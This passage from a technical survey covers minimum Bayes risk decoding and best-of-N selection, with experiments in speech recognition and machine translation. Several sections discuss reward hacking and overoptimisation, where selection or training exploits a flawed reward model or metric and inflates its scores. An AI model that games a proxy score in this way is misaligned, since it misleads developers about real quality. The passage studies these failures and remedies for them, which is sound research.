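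This is 0.64 for 4 samples and 4.5 for 256. The formula isn't exact for MBR selection, because a candidate's score depends on the rest of the batch. But no method of picking one of *N* independent samples can make any response more than *N* times as likely as before, so the divergence can't exceed ln *N*.

The classic experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human raters. They trained smaller proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, selected responses with the proxies, and scored the winners with the large model. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the "gold" reward followed

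$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The true score rises, peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and then falls while the proxy's score keeps climbing. This form, chosen using at most 1,000 samples per prompt, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues also show that independent normal noise can't explain the fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus such noise, each increase in the proxy score should raise the true reward by a fraction of that increase, equal to the true reward's share of the proxy's variance. That fraction is about 79% in the table above with 256 pseudo-references. The true reward should then keep rising with the proxy score, so the real errors must have some other form. They could be rare and large, as in the 1% example, or grow as responses become more unusual.

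*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward model's error by its mean squared error *ε*² on ordinary samples from the base model. Since selection makes a response at most *N* times as likely, the mean squared error on selected responses is at most *Nε*², and the root-mean-square error is at most *ε*√*N*. For *ε* = 0.05, the root-mean-square bound is 0.1 with 4 candidates and 0.8 with 256. Normally distributed errors of the same size would give an overestimate of at most about 0.14 with 256 candidates, so a reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how it will behave under selection. The same bounds apply to *a(h)* in MBR selection.

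Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-*N* does worse once *N* passes a threshold, and that in the worst case every method loses at least ¼*ε*√*C* compared with a target policy. *C* measures how rarely the base model produces the target's answers. It is 100 if the target always gives one answer and the base model gives that answer 1% of the time. Their alternative to best-of-*N* limits how far selection can move from the base model, and its performance does not decline as *N* grows.

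Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They list four ways the average true reward can change as selection gets stronger: it keeps rising, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or keeps falling. Their theorem states that it changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward, but this is too general. If a response at proxy percentile *t* has true reward *t* − *t*¹⁰ + *t*¹⁰⁰, the average under best-of-*N* rises to 0.55 with 4 samples, falls to 0.45 with 25 and rises again to 0.58 with 100. For best-of-*N*, the conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases, which may be common in practice.

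The remedy Khalaf and colleagues propose is to find this turning point. They use a small set of true scores to choose *N*, or to tune soft best-of-*N*, which picks a candidate at random with a higher probability for higher scores. In a synthetic test where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 responses, this hedging still raised the true reward by 10% over ordinary best-of-*N* from about 50 samples on. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried soft selection on robot-control models with 75 candidates and found only a modest benefit. No single setting was best for both completing the task safely and avoiding violations.

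*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty for unusual responses. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and a response counts as unusual if the network predicts its features poorly. With the penalty, performance kept improving as *N* grew. The MBR term that Jinnai and colleagues add to a reward also favours typical responses. Both remedies rely on the scorer's worst errors being among unusual responses, so neither would help with a flaw that most of the responses exploit.

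More training data for the reward model raises the peak, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a ceiling on the true gain that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. In the simplest version of the model, 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by only about 40%. The paper tests this using proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The predicted curve fitted the results well, but for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well (an *R*² of 0.990 against 0.992).

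### What the convergence guarantees cover

The regret bound by Ichihara and colleagues, in which the sampling error shrinks as 1/√*n*, assumed the right utility. A corollary replaces it with a proxy. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

$$\text{regret} \leq 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{|D|}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + 2d\,\alpha_{err}$$

Here |*D*| is the number of training examples, *d* the dimension of the embedding, and *α_err* the largest distance between the true and learned embeddings of any sampled text. The first two terms shrink with more data and more samples, but the last does not, as the paper acknowledges.

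Its size is unclear. With 768 dimensions and an *α_err* of only 0.01, the last term is about 15, even though the utility never exceeds 1. The proof in the paper's appendix reaches a result without the factor *d*, so the term would be 0.02.

The proof changes only the candidate's embedding, so the average error is the dot product of the candidate's embedding error and the average pseudo-reference embedding. This candidate-level error is zero only if the two vectors are orthogonal.

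The bound also uses the same *n* for both meanings of pool size. It treats *α_err* as a constant, but *α_err* is a maximum over the sampled texts, so it can only stay the same or increase as more texts are drawn.

The corollary also makes the strong assumption that the model is just a random collection of |*D*| human answers. Ichihara and colleagues present this as an informal worst case, since real models are better than a lookup table. But this assumption rules out any systematic difference between the model's answers and people's, which their main theorem allows.

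They also compare the rule with selecting the mode, and find that MBR selection has the smaller bound once *n* is large enough. With 768 dimensions, unlimited training data and *δ* = 0.05, this requires about 138,000 samples. The two bounds also measure different things (lost utility and lost probability), so the comparison does little to explain results with 30 or 256 samples.

### Bias and diversity

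Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, start from the gap between a candidate's average score and the score that people would give it. Let *q* be the human score, *f_j* the utility against pseudo-reference *j*, and *f̄* the average of those utilities. For one candidate,

$$(q - \bar{f})^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_j (q - f_j)^2}_{\text{bias}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_j (\bar{f} - f_j)^2}_{\text{diversity}}$$

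The full theorem averages this over the candidates. "Bias" means how far the individual scores are from the human one, and "diversity" means how far they are from each other. If people give a candidate 0.6 and its scores against two pseudo-references are 0.5 and 0.7, the bias is 0.01, the diversity is 0.01, and the error of the average is zero because the individual scores are equally wrong in opposite directions.

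Adding a candidate-level error of 0.2 raises the scores to 0.7 and 0.9. The bias rises to 0.05 and the diversity stays at 0.01, which leaves an error of 0.04, the square of 0.2. A developer can't tell from the spread of the scores whether they are centered on the right value. Kamigaito and colleagues also warn that bias and diversity depend on each other, so raising one usually affects the other. They rewrite the diversity term using the covariance between scores from different pseudo-references, and this covariance does not shrink as *M* grows. It includes both shared errors and justified agreement that one candidate is better than another.

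Squared error is also an imperfect measure of how well the rule selects. If the utility overrates every candidate by 0.2, the squared error can be large even though the ranking is perfect. The theorem also averages over all candidates, while the rule returns only the highest-scoring one, whose error is likely to be above average. Kamigaito and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition does not explain the effect of the candidates' own diversity.

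Their experiments on translation, summarisation and image captioning agreed with the theory but could not test what happens when the utility is wrong. In place of human scores, the experiments used the metric's scores against human-written references, and they measured output quality with the same metric. If the metric overrates a candidate against every reference, human or sampled, the error is in both the score from human references and the score from sampled ones, so it cancels when the two are compared.

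### When the samples share a mistake

Even a perfect utility can't save the selection if it compares the candidates with wrong answers. Call *c(h)* the difference between a candidate's average true utility against the model's texts and its average against texts that competent people would write. Leaving out the noise and the reference-level error, the score becomes

$$\text{score}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \text{human}}[u(h, r)] + c(h) + a(h)$$

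If a weak model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 70% of its samples and Canberra in 30%, *c(h)* is positive for Sydney and negative for Canberra. The rule therefore penalizes the correct answer for differing from the model's usual mistake. Using more pseudo-references makes this error more consistent. Canberra is in the majority 16% of the time with 5 pseudo-references and less than 2% of the time with 25.

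A judge that knows Australia's capital might give Canberra a good score even against a reference that says Sydney. In the model above, this counts as a positive *a(h)* because the judge has mismeasured the similarity between the two texts, but it improves the choice. Reducing candidate-level error can therefore make the choice worse when the samples are wrong. A judge that knows the answer is also the best argument for best-of-*N*, which could return Canberra however rare it was among the samples.

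Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, address the model's errors by averaging over several models:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_h \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\sum_r p_\theta(r \mid x)\, u(h, r)\Big]$$

Each *θ* is one possible set of model weights. In practice, a program draws samples from several models, for example four, and scores every candidate either against the pooled samples or against each model's samples separately, adding up the results. If Sydney is the answer in 70% of one model's samples but only 20% of the other three's, its pooled share is 32.5% and Canberra is selected. If all four models learned the mistake from the same source and give Sydney in 70% of their samples, the pooled share is still 70%. Averaging over models reduces the errors that differ between them and keeps the ones they share, just as averaging over pseudo-references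 does with the utility's errors.

The results fit this. For English-to-German models trained from scratch, with candidates from beam search, a single model scored 75.2 on COMET. Combining four sets of weights from one training run also gave 75.2, while combining models from four independent runs gave 76.0. Across the experiments, improvements tended to be larger when the combined models gave more varied outputs.

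With fine-tuned models, by contrast, four independent runs did little better than four draws from one run (77.9 and 77.4, against 76.6 for the single averaged model). Daheim and colleagues suggest that the independent runs may have ended up in the same region of weight space. Each run trained only about 0.9 million new parameters on top of the same 2-billion-parameter model, so all four could inherit that model's errors. On an automatic check of factual consistency in news summaries, only one of the four combinations tested beat an ordinary single model (32.9 against 27.5).

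Averaging over models also leaves the utility's errors in place, because the same utility scores every model's samples. Agreement between the models is weak evidence that they are right. Daheim and colleagues use expected utility to decide when a system should decline to answer, which works when mistaken models disagree. When the models share a mistake, the wrong answer has high expected utility and the system gives it.

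## Experiments in speech recognition

Speech recognition is the cleanest test of MBR selection because its official quality measure can also serve as the loss. Developers grade recognisers by word error rate, which a program computes by comparing a transcript with a human one, without using a trained model. When MBR selection minimises expected word errors, the loss has no candidate-level error or pairwise noise relative to the official measure. Any remaining failures come from the recogniser's probabilities, shortcuts in the search, or a gap between word errors and what people want.

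### Word error rate

Line up a transcript with the reference so that they differ as little as possible, and count the wrong words (substitutions, *S*), missing words (deletions, *D*) and extra words (insertions, *I*). With *N* words in the reference,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Mangu, Brill and Stolcke (2000), in *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, give an example in which the correct transcript is "I'm doing fine". The recogniser's most probable transcript, "I do inside", has a probability of 0.16 but gets all three words wrong, a word error rate of 100%. "By doing fine" has a probability of only 0.11 but gets one word wrong, a rate of 33%. Minimising expected word errors selects "by doing fine". Across the ten most likely transcripts, "by" has a total probability of 0.45 in first position, "doing" 0.49 in second and "fine" 0.28 in third, which gives 1.22 expected correct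 words, against 0.79 for "I do inside".

Word error rate is exact but crude, because it counts every word equally. If someone says "do not take the tablets", a transcript that drops "not" and one that drops "the" both have a word error rate of 20%. A developer who wants to penalise the first error more has to write that into the loss. Goel and Byrne did something similar when, according to Mangu and colleagues, they improved the tagging of names in automatic transcripts by optimising a tagging score directly.

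### From lists to confusion networks

Stolcke and colleagues made the rule practical by restricting it to an N-best list, the *N* most probable transcripts, which served as both candidates and references. According to Xu and colleagues, the selected transcript was generally among the ten most probable, so the candidate list could be short even when the reference list was long. But the number of plausible transcripts grows roughly exponentially with the length of the utterance, so a list of fixed size covers less of the total probability for longer utterances.

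A lattice can contain orders of magnitude more transcripts than a list. It is a network in which each link is a word and each path from start to finish is a transcript, so transcripts can share links. A program can't simply add up expected errors link by link, because one changed word can shift the alignment of the whole sentence. Goel and Byrne searched lattices with A*, an algorithm that extends the most promising partial answers first, and Goel and colleagues later cut the lattices into segments to simplify the work.

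Mangu and colleagues avoided this problem by aligning all the paths at once. Their program merges links that carry the same word at about the same time, then groups competing words until the lattice becomes a row of slots called a confusion network. Each slot lists the possible words and their probabilities, including the probability of no word at all. The program outputs the most probable entry from each slot, so the result can be a sentence that no path in the lattice contained. The single alignment sometimes overstates the distance between two transcripts, but on sampled pairs the error counts differed by only 0.15 per utterance on average.

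The table gives their word error rates, in percent, for two sets of telephone conversations (Switchboard) and one of radio and television news.

| Method | Switchboard, set I | Switchboard, set II | Broadcast News |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most probable transcript | 38.5 | 42.9 | 33.1 |
| MBR over an N-best list | 37.9 | 42.3 | 33.0 |
| MBR over a confusion network | 37.3 | 41.6 | 32.5 |

The list gained almost nothing on broadcast news, where utterances averaged 17 words instead of 8. The confusion network gained 0.7 points there on utterances longer than 25 words and 0.3 points on shorter ones.

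Another run separated the two meanings of pool size, the amount of evidence used for scoring and the number of candidate transcripts. Mangu and colleagues took the word probabilities from the lattice but chose only among transcripts in the N-best list, and the error rate on set I was 37.6%. Better scoring evidence therefore accounted for 0.3 points of the improvement over the list, and the wider choice of transcripts accounted for the other 0.3. The extra candidates did no harm, as theory predicts when the loss has no flaw that a larger search could exploit.

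Before applying minimum Bayes risk selection, Mangu and colleagues had to divide the recogniser's acoustic scores (logarithms of how well each word fits the sound) by 12, because the raw scores put nearly all the probability on one transcript. Without that step, the rule would mostly have returned the most probable transcript.

### Sentence errors, characters and deletions

The methods that reduced word errors slightly increased the share of sentences containing an error. On set I, that share rose from 65.3% for the most probable transcript to 65.6% with the N-best list and 65.8% with the confusion network. This trade-off follows from the choice of loss. It suits someone searching an archive of recordings but not someone dictating an account number, where one wrong digit makes the whole number wrong. Xu and colleagues warn of "over-tuning" to word error rate when it is only a proxy for the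 risk that matters.

Xu and colleagues' Mandarin experiments measured the effect of minimising a different loss from the one used for evaluation. Mandarin is written without spaces between words, so the official measure counts wrong characters. When they minimised expected character errors, character error fell for all six of their recognisers, by 0.22 to 0.39 points compared with choosing the most probable transcript. When they minimised expected word errors instead, character error rose for all six, by 0.16 to 0.35 points. The mismatched loss raised character error by about as much as the matched loss lowered it, even though words and characters are closely related units and neither loss involves a trained model.

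The gains also depend on how uncertain the recogniser is. On Arabic news, where the error rate was already about 13%, the method of Xu and colleagues gave no improvement with one recogniser and raised the error rate by 0.1 and 0.2 points with the other two. They point out that word and sentence errors are more closely correlated when errors are rare, which leaves the rule less room for improvement.

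Combining recognisers helped much more than switching to MBR decoding. On English news, the best single system had a word error rate of 24.68% with its most probable transcript and 24.28% with MBR decoding. Decoding over four combined systems lowered the rate to 22.82%. Most of that improvement comes from correcting one model's probabilities with another's, so in this test model error mattered more than the choice of decision rule.

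Confusion networks can also drop words. Suppose a slot gives 0.3 to "be", 0.3 to "been" and 0.4 to no word. Leaving the slot empty gives 0.6 expected errors and choosing either word gives 0.7, so the gap is the right choice under word error rate, even though there is a 60% chance that the speaker said something there. The gap becomes a mistake when the program puts "be" and "been" in separate slots instead of treating them as alternatives, because "no word" may then be the most probable option in both.

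When Mangu and colleagues left the word probabilities out of the alignment step, deletions rose 18%, from 1,837 to 2,165. Substitutions and insertions fell, so the total error rate rose only from 37.3% to 37.6%.

### Tests on modern recognisers

Current neural recognisers usually generate transcripts token by token with beam search. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks* (Jinnai, 2025) compared beam search with MBR selection among random samples. Selection inflates whichever score it optimises, so the study used BLEU as the utility and word error rate as an off-target metric. The table shows word error rates, in percent, on 2,620 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings. Whisper is OpenAI's family of recognisers, and the last two models come from Meta.

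| Model | Best beam search | MBR, 4 samples | MBR, 8 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper small | 6.7 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Whisper medium | 5.9 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Distilled Whisper | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| S2T small | 4.2 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| SeamlessM4T v2 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Sixty-four samples added little for the three standard Whisper models (error rates of 4.9%, 4.0% and 2.9%). For the two non-Whisper models, selecting from four or eight samples did worse than beam search at its best width. Beam search was erratic on the smaller Whisper models. Widening the beam from 1 to 20 raised the small model's error rate from 6.7% to 8.5% but lowered the medium model's from 8.7% to 5.9%. Some of the gain may therefore come from avoiding beam search failures rather than from consensus.

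The gains with Whisper models were otherwise broad. Jinnai found that selection lowered large-v3's error rate in all seven languages tested besides English and Japanese, including from 36.6% to 35.4% in Thai and from 18.0% to 14.2% in Hindi. It also improved a Japanese derivative of Whisper on three Japanese test sets. With background noise mixed into LibriSpeech, selection lowered the error rate at every noise level, including from 59.0% to 53.0% at one where the noise was much louder than the speech.

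The clear exception was AMI, a set of recorded meetings. With added noise, selection raised the word error rate from 38.0% to 56.8%. Many of the utterances are a single word such as "yeah", and the increase was concentrated in utterances shorter than six words. BLEU scores "yeah" as zero against "yes", so all the candidates can tie, and the choice between them is then close to random.

MetricX, the trained translation metric, improved slightly on the same AMI transcripts, from 2.28 to 2.20 (lower is better), while word errors rose by half. This is a hidden error in the sense defined earlier. A developer who evaluated only with MetricX would have missed the increase in word errors.

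### What selection cannot recover

Researchers measure the quality of a candidate pool with an oracle, which uses the human transcript to pick the candidate with the fewest errors. For Whisper large-v3 on the first 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings, the word error rate was 4.2% with beam search, 3.3% with MBR selection and 1.3% with the oracle. MBR selection and the oracle chose from the same 64 samples, so the samples contained much better transcripts than the ones MBR selected.

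*The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (Novosad, 2026) examines where such errors remain. The recogniser uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which predicts a token or a blank for each short frame of audio and then merges the predictions into text. On the harder LibriSpeech development set, greedy decoding had a word error rate of 6.02%, and an oracle that picked the best of 128 candidates had a rate of 3.53%. Even a perfect selection rule would therefore leave nearly three fifths of the errors.

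The recogniser's own probabilities did not help with the rest. With 128 candidates, MBR selection under these probabilities changed the greedy output for only 11 of 2,864 utterances. Changes were rare because the distribution was so peaked, much as the half-probability theorem would suggest. With 16 candidates, none of eleven scoring methods based on the recogniser's internal signals beat greedy decoding by a statistically significant margin.

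Novosad then weighted the pseudo-references with RoBERTa, a language model that scores how natural a text is without access to the audio. The loss was still computed directly, this time as the character error rate. The word error rate fell from 6.02% to 5.53%, and from 5.96% to 5.42% on a held-out set. RoBERTa was used to estimate the probabilities *p*, not the utility, so the gain came from a better distribution over transcripts.

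Most of the recoverable errors remained. A better candidate than the greedy one existed for 964 utterances, and the rule selected the best available candidate in 137 of them. In 83% of the 964, its choice was within one word of the best. A one-word difference is small by any average measure, but it can reverse the meaning of an utterance if the word is "not".

On recordings from the European Parliament, none of the 128 candidates improved on greedy decoding for 91.5% of utterances, even though greedy decoding had a word error rate of 18.29%. The oracle reached only 17.97%, and MBR selection reached 18.33%, which is not significantly different from greedy decoding. The candidates varied considerably in spelling and wording, but almost all of the variation was for the worse. Varied samples therefore do not always include a correct answer.

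Using word error rate as the loss would have lowered the word error rate on the development set from 5.53% to 5.46%. Novosad leaves this result out of the main comparison, arguing that optimising and reporting the same measure is circular. That caution makes sense if word error rate is a proxy for something else. But if word errors are what matters, the 0.07-point reduction is a real improvement, because the selection rule doesn't use the human transcript.

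### Training on expected word errors

Developers have also trained recognisers to lower expected word errors directly. For audio *x* with human transcript *y\**, take a list of hypotheses *h₁*, …, *hₙ*, rescale their probabilities to sum to one, and average their errors:

$$J = \sum_i \hat{p}_i\, L(h_i, y^*), \qquad \hat{p}_i = \frac{p(h_i \mid x)}{\sum_j p(h_j \mid x)}$$

Differentiating with respect to the model's weights gives

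$$\nabla J = \sum_i \hat{p}_i\,\big(L(h_i, y^*) - J\big)\,\nabla \log p(h_i \mid x)$$

Training moves against this gradient, so it lowers the probability of hypotheses with more errors than average and raises the probability of those with fewer. If three hypotheses have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and contain 2, 1 and 0 errors, the average is 1.3 and the weights on the three terms are +0.35, −0.09 and −0.26. Novosad tested a version that samples the hypotheses and subtracts their unweighted average error, which makes it a form of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm.

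The formula resembles MBR selection, but it scores every hypothesis against what a person wrote rather than against the model's other outputs, so agreement between hypotheses doesn't improve their scores. However, a mistake that every hypothesis shares has no effect on the gradient, because it raises each hypothesis's loss and the average loss by the same amount.

The variants differ mainly in the unit they count. Minimum word error training counts words, minimum phone error training counts phones (the individual sounds of speech), and state-level MBR training counts audio frames that the hypothesis assigns to the right state of the acoustic model. Stolcke, in *Improved Discriminative Training Using Phone Lattices*, proposed a related measure that counts frames with the right phone, and found that it had a small but consistent advantage over phone errors when combined with another training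 criterion. Doumpiotis and Byrne (2004), in *Pinched Lattice Minimum Bayes Risk Discriminative Training*, kept the ordinary edit distance and addressed its main difficulty, which is that the list of hypotheses can become impractically long.

Smaller units bring their own mismatches. A frame count weights a word by how long it lasts, so losing a five-frame "a" costs a tenth as much as losing a fifty-frame name. Povey and Woodland (2002), in *Minimum Phone Error and I-Smoothing for Improved Discriminative Training*, avoided exact alignment by judging each word or phone in a hypothesis by the share *e* of a reference unit that it overlaps in time:

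$$\text{credit} = \begin{cases} -1 + 2e & \text{if it is the same unit} \\ -1 + e & \text{if it is a different one} \end{cases}$$

A wrong word scores 0 if it covers the whole reference word and −0.5 if it covers only half, while leaving the word out scores 0. All three cases count as one error under word error rate, so the approximation favours deletions. Povey and Woodland report only total error rates, so their results cannot show whether this made their recognisers drop more words.

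Their results show that a better training score can accompany worse transcripts. They trained on 68 hours of telephone speech, with and without smoothing that pulls the model toward its conventional estimates where data are scarce.

| Training | Phone accuracy criterion, training data | Test word error rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 0.66 | 46.6 |
| Minimum phone error, no smoothing | 0.80 | 50.7 |
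| Minimum phone error, smoothed | 0.79 | 43.1 |

The two minimum-phone-error runs reached nearly the same training score but differed by 7.6 points on new speech. The references were human transcripts, so the failure looks like overfitting to the training recordings rather than shared mistakes among pseudo-references. With the same light smoothing, training on word errors gave a lower word error rate than training on phone errors on the training data (25.9% against 26.2%), but a slightly higher one on test data (43.3% against 43.1%). Training with the loss closest to the official measure therefore did not improve test results, whereas in the Mandarin selection experiments the choice of unit mattered for every recogniser.

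With modern recognisers, this kind of training can have very little to learn from. All four of Novosad's runs on the main CTC model made it much worse, raising the word error rate from 6.67% to between 12.85% and 15.57%. On a sample of the training recordings, the best of four hypotheses improved on greedy decoding by only 0.007 points. Novosad suggests reward hacking as an explanation but concedes that noise alone could produce the same pattern. Noise seems more likely, since the reward counted real errors against human transcripts. For a second model, the best hypothesis improved on greedy decoding by 0.74 points, but training still raised the word error rate from 7.07% to 7.31%.

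### Trained scorers in speech

A few of these experiments used a trained model as the scorer, and the results depended heavily on how the system used its scores. When Novosad returned the candidate that RoBERTa rated highest out of 128, the word error rate rose from 6.02% to 9.75%. Weighting the pseudo-references mildly by the same ratings reduced it to 5.53%. MBR selection also failed when the weights were sharper. With 16 candidates, its word error rate was 7.93%, because a few transcripts that RoBERTa rated highly dominated the average.

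Jinnai found a similar contrast with NoRefER, a language model that other researchers had trained to rank transcripts without a reference or the audio. Choosing the transcript it ranked highest out of 64 samples gave a word error rate of 7.3% on LibriSpeech, compared with 4.2% for beam search and 3.3% for MBR selection with BLEU. The comparison favours consensus, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of averaging, because the two methods also use different scorers. Jinnai suggests that NoRefER learned to distinguish the outputs of models of different sizes, which prepares it poorly for ranking samples from one model.

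Trained metrics did better as MBR utilities. On the same recordings, BLEURT gave a word error rate of 3.5% and similarity under a sentence-embedding model gave 3.4%, both close to BLEU. Selecting with the embedding model also gave the best semantic distance as measured by that same model (0.050, against 0.053 for BLEU), although selecting with BLEU produced fewer word errors. The difference is small, but it shows metric bias, which is detectable here because word error rate is an independent measure.

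This is encouraging for learned utilities, but it is an easy test for them. The audio limits the candidates, which tend to share most of their words, so there are few unusual texts for a utility to overrate. Results with a computed loss are even less informative about learned utilities, since edit distance has no learned errors for selection to exploit. Speech experiments can show how much the recogniser's probabilities, the pool of candidates and the unit of counting matter. Tasks such as translation are needed to show how a trained utility behaves when good answers can differ in almost every word.

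## Translation experiments scored by automatic metrics

Researchers grade translations with automatic metrics designed to predict human ratings, because correct translations of the same sentence vary too much to grade by counting word errors. Any metric that compares a translation with a reference can also serve as the utility in MBR selection. Translation experiments therefore show the effects of a flawed utility, but the metrics used to score the results are also flawed.

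### The metrics

BLEU measures how many of a candidate's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference, and penalises candidates that are too short. chrF does something similar with short sequences of characters, so a word with the wrong ending still earns partial credit. If *P* is the share of the candidate's sequences that occur in the reference, and *R* is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the candidate, then

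$$\text{chrF}_\beta = \frac{(1 + \beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

A larger *β* gives more weight to *R*, and so penalises omissions more heavily.

Overlap metrics like these give little credit for a paraphrase. Suppose the reference is "The committee postponed the meeting until Friday". "The panel put off the session until Friday" is a good translation, but only four of its eight words match. "The committee postponed the meeting until Monday" matches on six of its seven words but gives the wrong day.

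Learned metrics handle paraphrases better, such as "panel" for "committee". COMET, BLEURT and MetricX are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations, and COMET also uses the source sentence. COMETKiwi, a related metric, scores a translation using only the source, without a reference translation. BERTScore compares words using the embeddings of a general language model. Some of these metrics can miss errors in numbers and names.

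These experiments typically use one metric, the utility, to select a translation by comparing candidates with pseudo-references, and then use several metrics to score the selected translation against a human reference. If the utility is also used for scoring, its score is inflated because selection favors candidates that it overrates. A metric not used for selection avoids this problem only to the extent that its errors differ from the utility's.

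### Biases that come from the utility

Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether MBR selection would fix known faults of beam search, such as translations that are too short. They used overlap metrics as utilities, with up to 100 samples per sentence. The table gives the average length in tokens for two of their language pairs.

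| Output | German to French | Danish to Esperanto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human reference | 20.19 | 11.91 |
| Random sample | 19.99 | 11.73 |
| Beam search | 19.62 | 11.61 |
| MBR with chrF, *β* = 0.5 | 18.02 | 10.63 |
| MBR with BLEU | 19.55 | 11.51 |
| MBR with METEOR | 20.38 | 12.23 |
| MBR with chrF, *β* = 2 | 20.89 | 12.50 |

The samples had almost the right length, so the length differences between the MBR rows come from the utility. With *β* = 0.5 the French translations were 11% shorter than the references, and with *β* = 2 they were 3% longer. A utility that mostly rewards precision favours short candidates against nearly every pseudo-reference, so the shortening is a candidate-level error.

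Müller and Sennrich tried to correct the bias by scoring each pair in both directions and taking the harmonic mean. With chrF at *β* = 2, this reduced the average French length to 19.40, again too short, possibly because a short candidate leaves out details that the other samples don't share and so disagrees with them less.

The translations MBR selected also overused common words and underused rare ones, though less than beam search did. Random samples had roughly the right proportions. A rare word appears in few samples, so using it adds little to a candidate's score against the others.

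The same mechanism protected against some serious failures. Müller and Sennrich corrupted the training data by replacing some target sentences with copies of the source, which teaches the model to leave text untranslated. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, around half of the beam search outputs were copies too, compared with fewer than 10% of the MBR outputs. MBR selection had a large advantage when 5% to 25% of the examples were copies, exceeding 10 BLEU points for Arabic to German.

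This protection should fail if copies become common enough, as it would for any bad output. If a copy has a utility of 0.1 against an ordinary translation, and ordinary translations have 0.5 against each other, minimum Bayes risk selects a copy once copies make up about 31% of the samples.

Müller and Sennrich also trained a German-to-English model on medical text and tested it on software manuals, the Koran, laws and film subtitles. MBR selection beat beam search in two of the four new domains and produced fewer hallucinations, which they defined as translations with almost no character overlap with the reference. On text like the training data, it came close to beam search as the number of samples grew but did not overtake it.

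### Selecting with one metric and judging with others

Learned utilities produce much larger gains, but these are harder to interpret. Soetedjo and colleagues translated the English-to-German test set of WMT22, an annual translation competition, with M2M100, a multilingual model with 418 million parameters. They drew 256 candidates for each of the 2,037 sentences and selected among them with five utilities. The table shows how much each score changed from a baseline without MBR selection when they used 256 pseudo-references.

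| Utility | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | COMET | BERTScore | COMETKiwi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| chrF | +0.1 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| BLEURT | −1.4 | −0.1 | +7.4 | +2.0 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| COMET | −0.5 | +0.5 | +3.3 | +8.0 | +0.9 | +4.9 |
| BERTScore | 0.0 | +1.0 | +0.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 | −0.1 |

BLEURT and COMET, the two utilities trained on human ratings, each give higher scores to the translations selected with them. Translations selected with COMET score 6.0 points higher on COMET than those selected with BLEURT, but 4.0 points lower on BLEURT. At least one of the two metrics must therefore score its own selections too highly.

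Soetedjo and colleagues call this pattern metric overfitting and describe it as universal, but their results do not show that selection made the translations worse. They standardised each metric across the decoding methods they compared, then averaged all the metrics except the utility. This average rose for every utility, by between 0.06 (BLEU) and 0.87 (COMET). Selection with COMET raised every score except BLEU.

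The off-target average is not fully independent evidence either, because COMET's high average includes a 4.9-point rise in COMETKiwi, a metric with a similar design. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) found that neural metrics overrate MBR output compared with human ratings, even when the output was selected using a different neural metric.

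*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) reports less favourable results against greedy decoding. Selection with neural metrics always lowered the overlap scores, and selection with overlap metrics rarely improved any score. Neural metrics mostly gave consistent results, but BLEURT and COMET conflicted on English to Chinese. For Chinese to English, the paper also used two language-model judges as utilities, one of them Prometheus 2. Selecting with either judge raised that judge's scores but lowered the scores from all the dedicated translation metrics. The off-target metrics did reveal a problem in this case, perhaps because the judges share fewer errors with the translation metrics than those metrics share with each other.

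The choice of utility seems to matter more than the language pair. Sakai and colleagues reweighted the parts of the MBR score in twelve translation tests with M2M100. The effects were similar across language pairs but differed between utilities.

### The number of pseudo-references

Soetedjo and colleagues kept the 256 candidates and varied only the number of pseudo-references.

| Utility | Pseudo-references | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET |
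| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEURT | 4 | 20.5 | 59.2 | 76.3 |
| BLEURT | 32 | 21.6 | 60.9 | 77.1 |
| BLEURT | 256 | 21.8 | 61.1 | 77.2 |
| COMET | 4 | 21.9 | 56.5 | 82.3 |
| COMET | 32 | 22.4 | 57.1 | 83.1 |
| COMET | 256 | 22.7 | 57.1 | 83.1 |

Adding pseudo-references raised scores on both the metric used as the utility and the other metrics, and most of the improvement came from the first 32. The theory predicts this if extra pseudo-references mainly cancel pairwise noise.

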